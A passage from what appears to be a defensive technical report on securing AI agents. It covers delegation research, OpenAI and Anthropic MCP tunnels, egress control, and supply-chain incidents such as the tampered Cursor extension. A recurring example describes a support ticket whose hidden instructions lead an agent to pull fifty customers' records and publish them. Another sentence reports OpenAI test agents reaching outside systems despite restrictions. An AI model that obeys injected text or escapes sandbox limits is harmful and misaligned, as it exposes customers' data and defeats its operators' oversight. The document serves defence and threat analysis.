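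In an intermediate option, each organisation vouches for its own agents and agrees with selected partners to accept each other's signatures. One of the 2026 research designs takes this approach.

### Three research designs

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, gave each organisation a certificate authority that could vouch only for its own agents. Their software checks the caller's certificate and compares its model, instructions and selected tools with an approved version. It then checks each tool call against a set of rules, and all these checks run outside the language model.

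They tested the design in a simulation with 14 attacks and five models, repeating each attack in several variations. Other language models judged the results. Without the checks, the system contained 43% of the attacks, often because the model happened to refuse. With all the checks on, it contained 84%, and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request. The improvement was largest where the agent's credentials stayed valid but something behind them had changed. Containment rose from 0% to 100% when an attacker replaced the agent's model, and from 27% to 100% when the attacker rewrote its standing instructions.

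These results support checking the model and instructions as well as the program. They are less informative about real networks, because the simulation ran in one process and the software checked an agent's configuration only when a request first entered the group of organisations, not for agents further along the chain. Nguyen and Husain also state that their configuration checks do not defend against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, so ticket 4128 would pass them.

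A token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) addresses this weakness by storing each delegation as a link in a live graph of users, agents and resources, which the system checks whenever an agent makes a request. A link can have conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or working only on secure hardware. A company can keep its existing access rules, because the links only add conditions that an agent has to meet.

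They prove mathematically that the added layer preserves the existing rules and that an agent gets access only with a valid delegation. They also measured how much the layer slows access checks on large artificial sets of rules. None of this tests whether the design stops attacks on a working agent. The proofs show that the system applies a company's rules correctly, but security still depends on whether those rules are sensible.

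The third design is for chains in which an agent is compromised after the work has begun. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the permissions an agent received, *D*, from those it can use at a given moment, *E(t)*. Under the rule *E(t)* ⊆ *D*, the usable permissions can shrink and recover but never exceed those the agent received. If the support agent shows signs of compromise, the tax agent keeps its credentials but loses some or all of its permissions for the work that came from the support agent. Its work for finance continues. If the tax agent reads something malicious, the system also reassesses the parts of the support agent's task that depend on the tax agent.

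Khan and Syed work through examples of these decisions and leave experiments for later. Their design relies on a separate system to detect the compromise. If required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date, the design denies the request. This is safe, but unreliable monitoring could stop a lot of legitimate work.

### A correct identity and the wrong purpose

Suppose the invoicing company does everything above, and Ana asks the support agent about ticket 4128, which contains a hidden request for fifty other customers' details. The agent passes every identity and token check, and Ana's job allows her to read any customer's record, so the database returns all fifty. The log correctly shows that the support agent read them for Ana, even though she didn't ask for them.

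*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains this by distinguishing two chains. One runs from Ana to the agent to the database and records who gave authority to whom. The other runs from the ticket to the model to the query and records where the content came from. Identity standards cover the first chain, but the attack travels along the second. The system would need to check both before each call to detect that a stranger's text had prompted a query made with Ana's authority.

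Booth and colleagues point to this gap when they ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Having the agent state its purpose with each request isn't enough, because the model writes that statement after reading the ticket, so an attacker who can influence the query can influence the stated purpose too. The purpose has to come from a source the ticket can't influence.

Biometric Update describes a way to do this for narrow requests. When an employee asks for permission to view a dashboard, the system shows her exactly what the agent will submit. Once she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action. The receiving system accepts a matching request once and requires a new confirmation for a different dashboard. For higher-risk requests, the confirmation should involve something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint. In SUDP,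 a similar design Zhou and Zhang survey, a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the description the user approved.

For ticket 4128, the company could limit the token to the customer who submitted the ticket, much like Hardy's capability. Zhou and Zhang's survey also explains why the company should limit reading and sending separately, since permission to read a record does not include permission to pass it on. Even if the agent needs a second customer's record, it doesn't need to copy that record into a public code change.

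Approvals of this kind can become outdated. A customer might change their email address after Ana approves a message to them, or Ana might withdraw her approval while the message is still in a queue. The system should check the approval again when it sends the message.

An open-ended request like "find out what went wrong" is still hard to limit in advance, and if the agent asks Ana to confirm every step, she will soon approve without reading. The company could instead let the agent read up to three customers' records per ticket, enough to compare an invoice with similar ones. That would stop the agent from collecting fifty for ticket 4128. Surapani and colleagues see limiting what an agent can gather over many permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems. An attacker could get around the per-ticket limit by submitting seventeen tickets that each ask for three customers' records,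 so the company would also need to count records across tickets from the same sender, but a sender can use more than one email address.

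## Private connections to hosted agents: the OpenAI and Anthropic tunnels of May 2026

A valid token is only useful if the agent's requests can reach the server that accepts it. This is simple while the invoicing company runs the support application in its own building. If the company moves the support agent to a service hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic, the provider's computers run the agent's loop and send its tool calls. But the ticket and database servers stay on the company's private network, behind a firewall that rejects connections from the internet. In May 2026, both providers introduced tunnels that let their hosted agents call MCP servers on a customer's private network.

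### Older ways to let a provider in

The company could give the database server a public address and set the firewall to accept connections only from the provider's addresses. But a provider may use the same addresses for many customers, so another customer's agent might also get past the firewall, and only the server's own token check would stop it.

A virtual private network (VPN) joins two networks over an encrypted connection, and peering links two cloud networks directly. Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, explains why OpenAI built a tunnel and argues that VPNs and peering often give broader access than a single MCP server needs. A company can add rules that restrict the provider to one machine, but a missing rule could leave other machines open to the provider.

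Large cloud companies also sell private links, which let one customer make a single service available to another over the cloud company's own network. A private link exposes much less than a VPN, but the AI provider has to support it on the same cloud, and a company that keeps its database in its own building has to connect the building to that cloud first.

| Connection | What the company exposes | Who can send requests |
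|---|---|---|
| Public address with an allow-list | One server | Any program that sends from the listed addresses |
| VPN or peering | Every machine that the network rules don't exclude | Machines on the provider's joined network |
| Private link | One service | The cloud accounts that the company approves |
| Provider's tunnel | The servers the company lists in the tunnel's settings | Agents in the company's account with the provider |

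With a tunnel, the provider's account settings largely determine who can reach a private server. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account could connect a new agent to the database server without changing anything on the company's network. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* therefore recommends single sign-on for these accounts, so that the company's sign-in rules apply to the people who manage tunnels.

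### A request through OpenAI's tunnel

An administrator first creates a tunnel in OpenAI's settings and receives an identifier for it, as OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* explains. The company then runs a program called `tunnel-client` on a machine that can already reach the ticket server. The program uses an API key to prove to OpenAI that it may serve this tunnel. When Ana asks ChatGPT about ticket 4127, the call takes this route:

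1. The model names `get_ticket`, and ChatGPT sends the call to an endpoint that OpenAI hosts.
2. OpenAI's tunnel service places the call in a queue for the company's tunnel.
3. The client has already asked OpenAI for work over an outgoing HTTPS connection. OpenAI holds that request open until a call arrives, a method called long polling, and then returns the call to the client.
4. The client forwards the call to the ticket server, using an internal address that only works inside the company's network.
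5. The ticket server replies to the client, which sends the reply to OpenAI in another outgoing request.

The firewall records only ordinary outgoing web traffic. Kurylenko says OpenAI chose long polling partly because company networks already handle such traffic, and partly because it lets the client collect only as many calls as it can process.

The whole round trip, including time in the queue, has to finish within 120 seconds. If a call waits 50 seconds for a busy client, the server has at most 70 left, and progress messages don't extend the limit. If the server finishes a change just after the deadline, the agent receives an error and may try again. A server that changes records should therefore recognise repeated calls, so that a retry doesn't apply the same invoice credit twice.

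A developer can start the client on a laptop without waiting for a firewall change, which Kurylenko presents as an advantage. As a result, the people who manage the firewall may not know about every route into the network. OpenAI lets an organisation's owners decide who may create tunnels and who may run the client, but those permissions don't cover a tunnel that a developer creates under a personal account. The client uses OpenAI's normal API address by default, so a firewall that filters by address cannot block the tunnel without also blocking the API. The company would have to decrypt outgoing traffic and block the tunnel's web paths, or limit which machines may contact OpenAI.

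The tunnel can also carry calls to ordinary internal web services through a component named Harpoon. The company lists each permitted service under a label, along with the kinds of request allowed. The agent picks a label and cannot supply an address, so injected text cannot send it to an unlisted machine.

### A request through Anthropic's tunnel

Anthropic's design uses two programs inside the customer's network. `cloudflared`, an open-source connector from Cloudflare, opens a connection to Cloudflare's network and keeps it open. A proxy from Anthropic passes each request to the right server. The customer gives each server a name, such as `tickets`, and lists the matching internal address in the proxy's settings.

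According to Anthropic, when an employee uses such a server, Claude sends a call to the server's name. Cloudflare carries the call over the open connection to `cloudflared`, which passes it to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the call, looks up the internal address for `tickets`, checks that the address is in an allowed range and forwards the call. The reply returns along the same route.

Anthropic's *Architecture and components* notes that "outbound-only" describes the connection, not the requests that travel over it. The customer's firewall accepts no new connections from outside, but the provider's calls still enter the network.

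Anthropic and Cloudflare prove their identities to each other with certificates, and a check on network addresses helps keep unauthorised clients out of the tunnel. Anthropic's servers and the company's proxy also encrypt each call between themselves, inside the connection that Cloudflare carries. The proxy proves its identity with a certificate that the company issued, and Anthropic won't connect until the company has registered the authority that signed it. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, Cloudflare therefore cannot read calls or replies. Cloudflare does receive the network address and a fingerprint of the machine running the connector, the timing and volume of traffic, and the tunnel's assigned name.

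The third protection is OAuth, which the company has to configure on each MCP server. The tunnel delivers requests to the ticket server but doesn't sign in to it. Anthropic's *Authenticate to MCP servers behind a tunnel* explains that signing in involves both the user's browser and Anthropic's servers. Ana's browser opens the company's sign-in page, where she approves access. Anthropic's servers then exchange the resulting code for an access token, and can do this through the tunnel if the authorization server is also private. MCP allows the company to leave OAuth off, but then the ticket server may have no reliable way to tell Ana's calls from a colleague's.

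Kurylenko objects to outside tunnel vendors because each is another company to review and trust, and another place where connection details collect. This objection applies partly to Anthropic's use of Cloudflare, because the second layer of encryption hides the contents from Cloudflare but not the connection details. OpenAI runs the relay itself, so it needs no separate tunnel vendor. Both providers still receive the tool results, because their models need to read them.

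### Keys, logs and ways to disconnect

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Keys the company holds | API key for the client, and optionally a client certificate | Tunnel token and the private keys behind the certificates |
| Who holds the employee's access token | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who can read calls and replies | The company and OpenAI | The company and Anthropic |
| Logs available to the company | Tunnel changes, calls from ChatGPT apps and the client's own logs | Logs from the connector, the proxy and each MCP server |
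| How the company can disconnect | Stop the client or delete the tunnel | Stop both programs or archive the tunnel |
| Who else could interrupt service | OpenAI | Anthropic or Cloudflare |

In Anthropic's design, anyone who steals the tunnel token and one of the private keys could pose as the company's proxy and read the calls, including the employees' access tokens. Anthropic recommends an automated setup based on workload identity, which avoids copying a long-lived secret by hand. But on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, that setup stores the token and keys together in one secret, so anyone who can read that secret gets both. The company should restrict access to it at least as tightly as access to the database.

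If the company suspects such a theft, it should archive the tunnel as well as stop its own programs. Of the two steps, only archiving cancels a copied token. Anthropic also advises customers to replace any access tokens that the affected MCP servers issued and to read the logs before opening a new tunnel.

OpenAI's audit log records when someone creates, changes or deletes a tunnel, but its compliance log doesn't record individual calls as tunnel events. The log for ChatGPT apps does cover calls that employees make there. According to OpenAI, the tunnel client leaves the raw contents of web requests out of its logs by default, so the logs don't become another copy of the customer database. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026) documents that the client also redacts the logs it exports for support. The MCP server is the best place to record the employee, tool, ticket and number of records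 returned, because all four can be available there whichever tunnel the company uses.

Anthropic's tunnel was still a research preview in late November 2026, and customers had to request access. Anthropic promises neither uptime nor support, and it may change or withdraw the product at any time. Cloudflare doesn't promise availability either. OpenAI doesn't label its tunnel a preview, although the client was only at version 0.0.10 in July 2026. OpenAI also doesn't let developers use the tunnel for plugins they publish publicly. Before its support staff rely on either tunnel every day, a company should plan how they would work during an outage.

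### The malicious ticket through a working tunnel

Suppose Ana asks the hosted agent to handle ticket 4128, which contains the hidden request for fifty other customers' details. The ticket server sends the text through the tunnel, and the model follows the request. The agent then calls `run_query` with Ana's valid token. The proxy forwards the call because the server is listed and its address is allowed. The database returns the fifty records even though every part of the tunnel has worked correctly.

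The agent next puts the records into a code change in the company's public repository on GitHub. The change goes from the provider's computers to GitHub without crossing the company's network. When the company ran the agent itself, this traffic passed through its firewall, and a gateway could have inspected or blocked it. Now the company's last chance to stop the records on its own network is when the database server sends them back through the tunnel.

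Anthropic's proxy is the first place inside the network where anyone can read the call, but it doesn't evaluate the call's contents. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels reference*, the proxy chooses a server by name and forwards the rest of the request unchanged.

OpenAI's size and rate limits don't prevent the leak either. One reply can be up to 10 MiB, enough for about 10,000 customer records of one kilobyte each, and a tunnel can carry 600 requests a minute for one application. OpenAI describes these limits as protections for its service, so the company using the tunnel needs its own, much lower limit on how many records the database server returns. Defences against injected text may stop the agent from making the query, but the tunnel doesn't add any.

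### Narrowing what the tunnel reaches

The company should first decide which servers each tunnel should reach. An agent that only sorts new tickets can use a tunnel that reaches only the ticket server, while Ana's agent uses a second tunnel that also reaches the database server. OpenAI allows 1,000 tunnels for each ChatGPT workspace, and Anthropic allows ten active tunnels for each Claude Enterprise organisation. An OpenAI tunnel can serve several organisations and workspaces, so the company should also remove any organisations or workspaces it added for testing.

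Limiting the tools has more effect on ticket 4128. The database server currently offers `run_query`, which accepts any query that the server's account may run. The company could replace it with a tool that takes a ticket number and returns the tax settings of the customer who submitted it. The agent could no longer query fifty customers at once, but it could call the tool with fifty other ticket numbers, so the company should still limit Ana's token to one ticket.

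A company that can't change a server can place a gateway in front of it. Anthropic's proxy can forward calls to the gateway as if it were the MCP server, and the gateway can reject a forbidden tool or an unusually broad query. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, can also evaluate each tool call automatically, then run, deny or pause it. This option dates from 10 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. The evaluation runs on Anthropic's side, so a company that wants to enforce its own rules still needs a gateway or a more restrictive server.

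The company can also put the tunnel software in its own network segment, separated from the rest of the network by firewall rules. By default, Anthropic's proxy may connect to any address in the three standard private ranges, which contain about 17.9 million addresses. The proxy forwards calls only to servers the company has listed, but if a server is listed by name, someone who can change where that name points could redirect calls to another machine in those ranges. Restricting the proxy to the exact addresses of the two MCP servers would prevent most such redirections.

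Firewall rules should stop the tunnel software from contacting anything inside the company except the MCP servers it serves. OpenAI's client can run beside an MCP server and connect to it locally, so it doesn't need wider access. The MCP servers need similar rules. If the ticket server can contact the payroll system, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the ticket server may be able to reach payroll, however tightly the tunnel is restricted.

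### Running the agent's commands on the company's computers

Many agents also run commands and code, usually in a sandbox on the provider's computers. With customer-hosted execution, the customer supplies the sandbox while the provider still runs the model and the agent's loop. Anthropic introduced this option as a public beta alongside its tunnel. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says customers can use their own machines or rent sandboxes from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. OpenAI added a similar option to its Agents API, which entered public beta on 10 September 2026, according to its release notes.

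InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems* (2026) attributes the demand to organisations that want autonomous agents but must keep internal systems and the places where agents run inside their security perimeter. Customer-hosted execution meets part of that need. The company can keep its source files on its own disks, install endpoint software in the sandbox and record every command. But the model still receives any text the agent reads, because it uses that text to generate the agent's next action. A company that is not allowed to send a file to the provider therefore has to keep that file away from the agent.

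Moving the sandbox also brings the agent's commands closer to private systems. If the sandbox shares a network segment with the database, injected text could make the agent probe the database without going through the MCP server and its checks. The company should give the sandbox its own segment and let it reach internal data only through approved MCP servers. It should also delete the sandbox after each task, so that a file altered during one task cannot affect the next.

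### Limiting outgoing connections

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. A company can block every outgoing connection from the sandbox except the few the agent needs. If a hijacked agent then tries to send customer records to the attacker's server, the connection fails.

A list of permitted sites is less effective when the attacker can use one of them. If the support agent may contact GitHub, the list allows it to change the company's public repository and may also allow it to post in a repository that the attacker controls. The company can prevent such posts by requiring all GitHub requests to go through a gateway that permits only its own repository. A person still has to approve changes to the company's repository.

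An agent can also get around the sandbox's limits through its web tools. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic began applying the list of allowed hosts for its restricted cloud sandboxes to the agent's web search and page-fetching tools. Until then, an agent might still have fetched pages from a site its sandbox could not contact. Fetching a page, like loading an image, can leak data through the web address. For example, a ticket could contain an instruction to open an address that ends with a customer's name and tax number.

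Anthropic made a second change the same day to reduce this risk. The page-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents now opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message, a search result or a page that the tool fetched earlier. The output of an MCP tool doesn't count, so the page-fetching tool cannot open a link that the agent found only in ticket 4128. If Ana pastes the ticket into the chat, however, the tool can open the link because it has appeared in her message. An attacker's page could also list many links and tell the agent to choose among them according to the data it has, but the attacker would first have to get the agent to open that page.

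A company that hosts its own sandbox has to do more of the work of restricting network access, because Anthropic's list of allowed hosts doesn't limit the web tools there. The company should set a separate list of permitted domains for those tools, an option Anthropic added in August, and use its own firewall for everything else that runs in the sandbox.

Egress control can also protect credentials. Anthropic lets customers store a key outside the sandbox and inserts it into a request as it leaves. This hides the key from the agent, as a proxy does, but the key still needs narrow permissions. Customers can choose whether Anthropic inserts the key into the request's headers, its body or both. Headers are usually safer, because some services publish or store the body of a request. For example, if Anthropic inserted a GitHub key into the text of a public comment, anyone could copy it.

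Agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 reached outside systems despite restrictions. The Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The invoicing company should therefore test its own limits from inside the sandbox. It can try to contact a forbidden site with a command, then with the web tool, and then through each MCP server that can make outside requests. It should repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool, because the new tool may use a route that the existing rules don't cover.

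## Tampered extensions and project files: the Cursor marketplace incident of October 2026

The limits on hosted agents don't cover the software on developers' own laptops. Many developers run a coding agent as an extension, an add-on that gives their code editor new features. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor owned by SpaceX, offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. The copy contained malware designed to give an attacker lasting access to the developer's machine.

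### What the tampered extension did

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the malicious copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. The notice named version 2.1.313, and Cursor later added 2.1.312. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) points out that the 5,000 figure refers to possible deliveries, not confirmed infections.

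The attacker added a short program to the start of the extension's main file and left the rest alone, so Claude Code looked the same as usual. Hall (2026) explains in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the program ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the developer had typed anything. Hall heads Phorion, which sells security software for Macs.

The program sent the attacker the machine's name, the user's name, the public IP address and the email address the developer used for code changes. It also sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked as if they held keys or passwords. Programs such as local MCP servers often read their credentials from these variables. The values stayed on the machine, but the attacker could tell from the names which machines held cloud credentials and were worth attacking first, as Hall points out in Help Net Security's *Claude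 Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*.

The program then prepared for remote login through SSH (Secure Shell), a standard way to access another computer. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that could log in as the developer, tried to turn on the machine's SSH service, and opened a tunnel to the attacker's server. Like the OpenAI and Anthropic tunnels, this one started as an outgoing connection. Separate scripts reopened the tunnel about once a minute and restarted after a reboot.

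On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights and an extension normally has only the developer's own rights. The attacker had also made programming mistakes. On a Mac, the program checked whether remote login was off, but without administrator rights the check returned an error. The program treated any result other than "off" as meaning that remote login was already on, so it skipped the step that would have enabled it.

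Cursor wrote that this part of the attack would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances" where someone had started the editor with administrator privileges. That understates the risk for some Macs. Hall notes that the backdoor was ready to use if the developer had already enabled remote login, as developers who sometimes work on their Mac from another machine are likely to have done.

### Detection and cleanup

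It is unclear who noticed the attack first. Phorion says it detected the backdoor, while OpenSourceMalware, in *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), thanks a person who alerted the site during the attack. Cursor says it removed the malicious version as soon as it was detected, which would mean that detection took most of the eleven hours.

Cursor then shut down the whole marketplace, checked the other extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. The company hosting the attacker's server took it offline, which stopped the tunnels.

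Uninstalling the extension doesn't clean a machine, because the attacker's key and scripts are stored outside the extension. Cursor published a command that looks for the key by its label, and scripts that remove everything the malware installed. Hall recommends searching for the key's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the key itself, because the label is only a comment. Cursor also told affected users to replace every credential the machine could reach, using a different, trusted machine.

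### Where the tampered copy came from

Early reports differed on which marketplace had offered the malicious version. Microsoft's terms prevent Cursor from using the main marketplace for Visual Studio Code, the editor Cursor is built on. Cursor relies instead on Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. OpenSourceMalware reported that the attacker had published the version on Open VSX and that the copy it analysed came from there, but later in the same article it acknowledged that the origin of the analysed files "is not established".

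Help Net Security likewise reported that Phorion had found the package on Open VSX, but Hall's advisory and the headline of Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) both place it in Cursor's marketplace. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, also disputed the Open VSX claim on 30 October.

If the Open VSX claim had been right, the attacker would probably have had Anthropic's publishing access. Anthropic said the attack had not compromised its systems or its employees' laptops, according to Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH*. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) says Microsoft published its own analysis on 30 October and reported no malicious copies on its marketplace or on npm.

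On 13 November, Cursor published a fuller account that largely settles both questions. Cursor says that the attacker used a stolen Cursor credential to place the tampered copies directly in the cache from which its marketplace serves extensions, and that neither Anthropic's extension nor Open VSX was compromised. The copies carried Anthropic's real extension ID, so users saw nothing unusual about the publisher.

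### From a read-only key to the marketplace

Cursor traces the theft to Fireworks AI, a supplier it used to train and run models. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a shared storage area and says Fireworks exposed the key. The key was read-only, as the principle of least privilege recommends. But the storage area contained records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and some included API credentials that nobody had removed.

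Those credentials let the attacker into several online services that Cursor used. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the services held archived code, usage figures, summaries of conversations with agents, and credentials that customers had sent to the support team. Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that by then the attacker had a credential for publishing extensions. Cline had made a similar mistake when it replaced its tokens but missed a critical one.

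This is Cursor's account, and Cursor has an interest in emphasising a supplier's part in the breach. But Network Security Magazine links the Fireworks breach to data thefts at Uber and Notion, which makes a problem at Fireworks more plausible. Even so, Cursor had shared the records that contained the unredacted credentials.

Agent records, like support tickets, are likely to contain secrets, because any password the agent reads in a settings file or a customer's message ends up in the session record. If the invoicing company keeps its support agent's records, it should remove credentials from each record before storing it and delete old records. It should also check the contents of any storage area it shares with a supplier, because the permissions on the supplier's key don't show whether the files it can read contain passwords.

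### Why an extension is a good place for an attacker

An extension runs with the developer's permissions. At the invoicing company, a tampered extension could read the product's source code, including unpublished parts, and any cloud keys stored on the laptop.

Developers also tend to get new versions without choosing them. Claude Code updates itself and its editor extensions when a user starts it, according to the US National Vulnerability Database. A developer who checked the extension carefully in September would have had no reason to check it again on 29 October.

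Checking the publisher helps against a different kind of attack, in which a fake extension imitates a real one. In 2025, a developer who used Cursor lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language, from Open VSX. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake copied the real extension's description and logo and appeared above it in search results. Its publisher's name was different, so a careful reader could have spotted it. After it was removed, another fake appeared under a name that differed from the real developer's by one letter, which looked the same in Cursor's font. The October copy came from a real publisher, and as Sharma told Help Net Security, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real."

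Sharma recommends watching how extensions behave, since a coding extension has no reason to plant SSH keys. Endpoint software therefore has a better chance of detecting an attack here than it had with ticket 4128. Outgoing connections and new commands are weaker signals, because a coding agent routinely produces both in legitimate work.

### Project settings that start programs

An attacker can also reach a developer's tools through a project the developer opens. Many editors and coding agents read settings files stored in the project's folder. These files can make the tool run a command whenever a session starts, for example to install what the project needs. Anyone who downloads the project therefore downloads the commands too.

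In October 2026, researchers at the security company JFrog described a worm known as testmetest, which spreads itself through npm packages and stolen developer credentials. ilSoftware.it reports that JFrog found altered files in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. The repositories contained settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code that tried to start the malware when a developer opened the project or began a session. Whether the malware started depended on what the tool allowed, and the number of repositories doesn't measure how many developers it reached.

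JFrog found genuine projects with signs of activity as far back as July, although an earlier investigation by the company SafeDep had seemed to show that the worm used only accounts belonging to the attackers. The malicious files were too large for GitHub's code search to index, so a company that searched its repositories in the usual way would have found nothing. JFrog's researchers found 26 repositories in their first pass and the rest by listing the stored files directly.

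NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an earlier worm of the same kind, Miasma, which activated when a developer opened a contaminated project folder in VS Code. On 5 June 2026, 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories went out of service within 105 seconds.

A more resistant model wouldn't have helped, because the tool reads the setting and runs the command without involving the model. The invoicing company's public plug-in repository is exposed to the same method. A stranger can propose a change that adds a settings file, and a reviewer who downloads the change to test it may run the command before reading any of the code. The settings files of coding tools therefore belong on the company's list of sensitive paths, and reviewers should read them on GitHub's website before downloading the change.

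Cleaning up after testmetest can also be dangerous, because some variants of this malware family delete the user's personal files when they detect that the stolen GitHub token no longer works. The company should therefore disconnect the machine and disable the malware before canceling the token. This departs from the usual advice to cancel a stolen token at once, and it gives the thief a little longer to use the token.

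### A mail tool that changed after approval

The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. It had worked properly at first, but Koi Security reported in September 2025 that a routine update had added malicious code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside mailbox. Postmark said that it had not made the package.

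A user who approved each email would have seen the expected tool, recipient and text, because the server added the extra copy after receiving the call. The server had a valid Postmark credential and was supposed to send mail. Egress control would also have helped little, because the copy left through the same mail service as the original.

### Controls and their costs

A company can allow its developers to install only approved extensions and MCP servers. This would probably have kept out the fake Solidity extension, and someone reviewing postmark-mcp might have asked why it didn't come from Postmark. An approved list would not have stopped the October attack, because the Claude Code extension would have been on it. Someone also has to review each request, though, and developers who wait too long may install the tool on a personal machine instead.

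Pinning a version means staying on it until someone deliberately changes it, but pinning only the version number may not be enough. Hall reports that version 2.1.313 was also withdrawn from npm and Microsoft's marketplace, so a genuine release with that number apparently existed. A developer who had pinned 2.1.313 and installed it on a new laptop that morning could have received the tampered copy. The pin should include a fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the contents, or the editor should check the publisher's signature.

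Pinned tools also miss security fixes. In June 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions that could let an attacker read a developer's files. Automatic updates make a tampered extension more dangerous, but they were also the quickest way to deliver this fix. Developers who had pinned an older version stayed exposed until they changed the pin.

A compromise is to delay updates. Cline's unauthorised release was available for eight hours and Cursor's tampered extension for eleven, so a one-day delay would have outlasted both. The delay has to run from the moment the marketplace first offered that exact file. If it runs from the version's release date, an attacker can replace the file behind an older version number and the delay will already be over. A delay does not protect against malware that stays hidden for weeks, as testmetest apparently did.

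The company needs an exception for urgent security fixes, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as urgent, so somebody should confirm that the fix is real from a source outside the marketplace, such as the maker's website. Delays also work partly because other people install the update sooner and notice problems. If everyone waited a day, some attacks would be discovered a day later.

Before running a command from a project's settings, the coding tool should show the exact command and wait for approval. Developers open many projects, and asking about every one would lead to the careless approvals that NIST warned about. The tool could remember approved settings and ask again only when they change. It should not skip approval for projects by known owners, because all 42 repositories in JFrog's count belonged to legitimate owners. Developers can open unfamiliar projects in a sandbox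 without credentials, which is slower to set up but limits the damage if they approve the wrong command.

Renewed approval can work the same way for MCP tools. The host stores the description and inputs that a user approved and stops the tool if either changes. This catches a server that rewrites its description to include hidden instructions for the model. It would have missed postmark-mcp if the update changed only the code. For a server that runs on the company's own machine, the host should therefore also check that the package's fingerprint hasn't changed. With a remote server, the company can't see the code and has to trust the operator or check the results. For a mail tool, it could regularly compare the recipients in the mail service's log with those in the agent's calls.

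If every new version needed approval, an extension that changes several times a month would produce more requests than anyone has time to investigate. The invoicing company could instead require a person's approval for new versions of anything that holds credentials or sends data out, and let a colour theme for the editor update automatically only if the editor can stop the theme from running code.

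## Poisoned packages in AI toolkits: LiteLLM, Tensorlake and Microsoft's Agent Framework

Unlike editor extensions, most of the packages in an agent's software are installed without a developer choosing them. When the invoicing company installs a toolkit for building agents, the installer also fetches every package the toolkit depends on, and every package those depend on. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of three packages for AI developers under the packages' real names: LiteLLM in March, Tensorlake in October and Microsoft's Agent Framework in November.

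### How a package runs its code

Cline's unauthorised npm release installed OpenClaw through an install script. Ordinary packages also use these scripts, for example to compile a component for a particular machine. Daws (2026) reported in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* that Tensorlake's malicious release used a script that npm runs before it installs the package. The script could run even if the developer never wrote code that used Tensorlake.

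Python's installer, pip, usually just copies files into a folder. But each time Python starts, it reads every file in that folder whose name ends in `.pth`. These files tell Python where else to look for code, and Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, the `.pth` file in one of the malicious Microsoft releases was 23 bytes long and held a single line, `import af_runtime_diag`. That line started the malware whenever any Python program ran in the same environment, even one unrelated to agents.

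This makes it risky to check whether a machine is affected. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* suggests the command `pip show agent-framework`, which prints the installed version. But pip is a Python program, so running it in an affected environment starts the malware again. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity advises isolating the machine before running Python or pip. A developer can instead look for the `.pth` file in the package folder with a file browser, or search the build logs for the version number.

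### LiteLLM and the scanner Trivy

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a program call models from many providers in one format. Companies that use it typically store the API keys for all their model providers there, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets every key.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free tool that developers run in build pipelines to check software for known flaws. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured job in Trivy's GitHub project that responded to code changes proposed by outsiders. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to alter 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. A tag is a label, such as "version 0.30", that points to a particular copy of the code, and anyone with enough access can make it point to a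 different copy. Pipelines that requested a version they had used for months therefore received the attackers' code, which collected whatever credentials the pipeline held.

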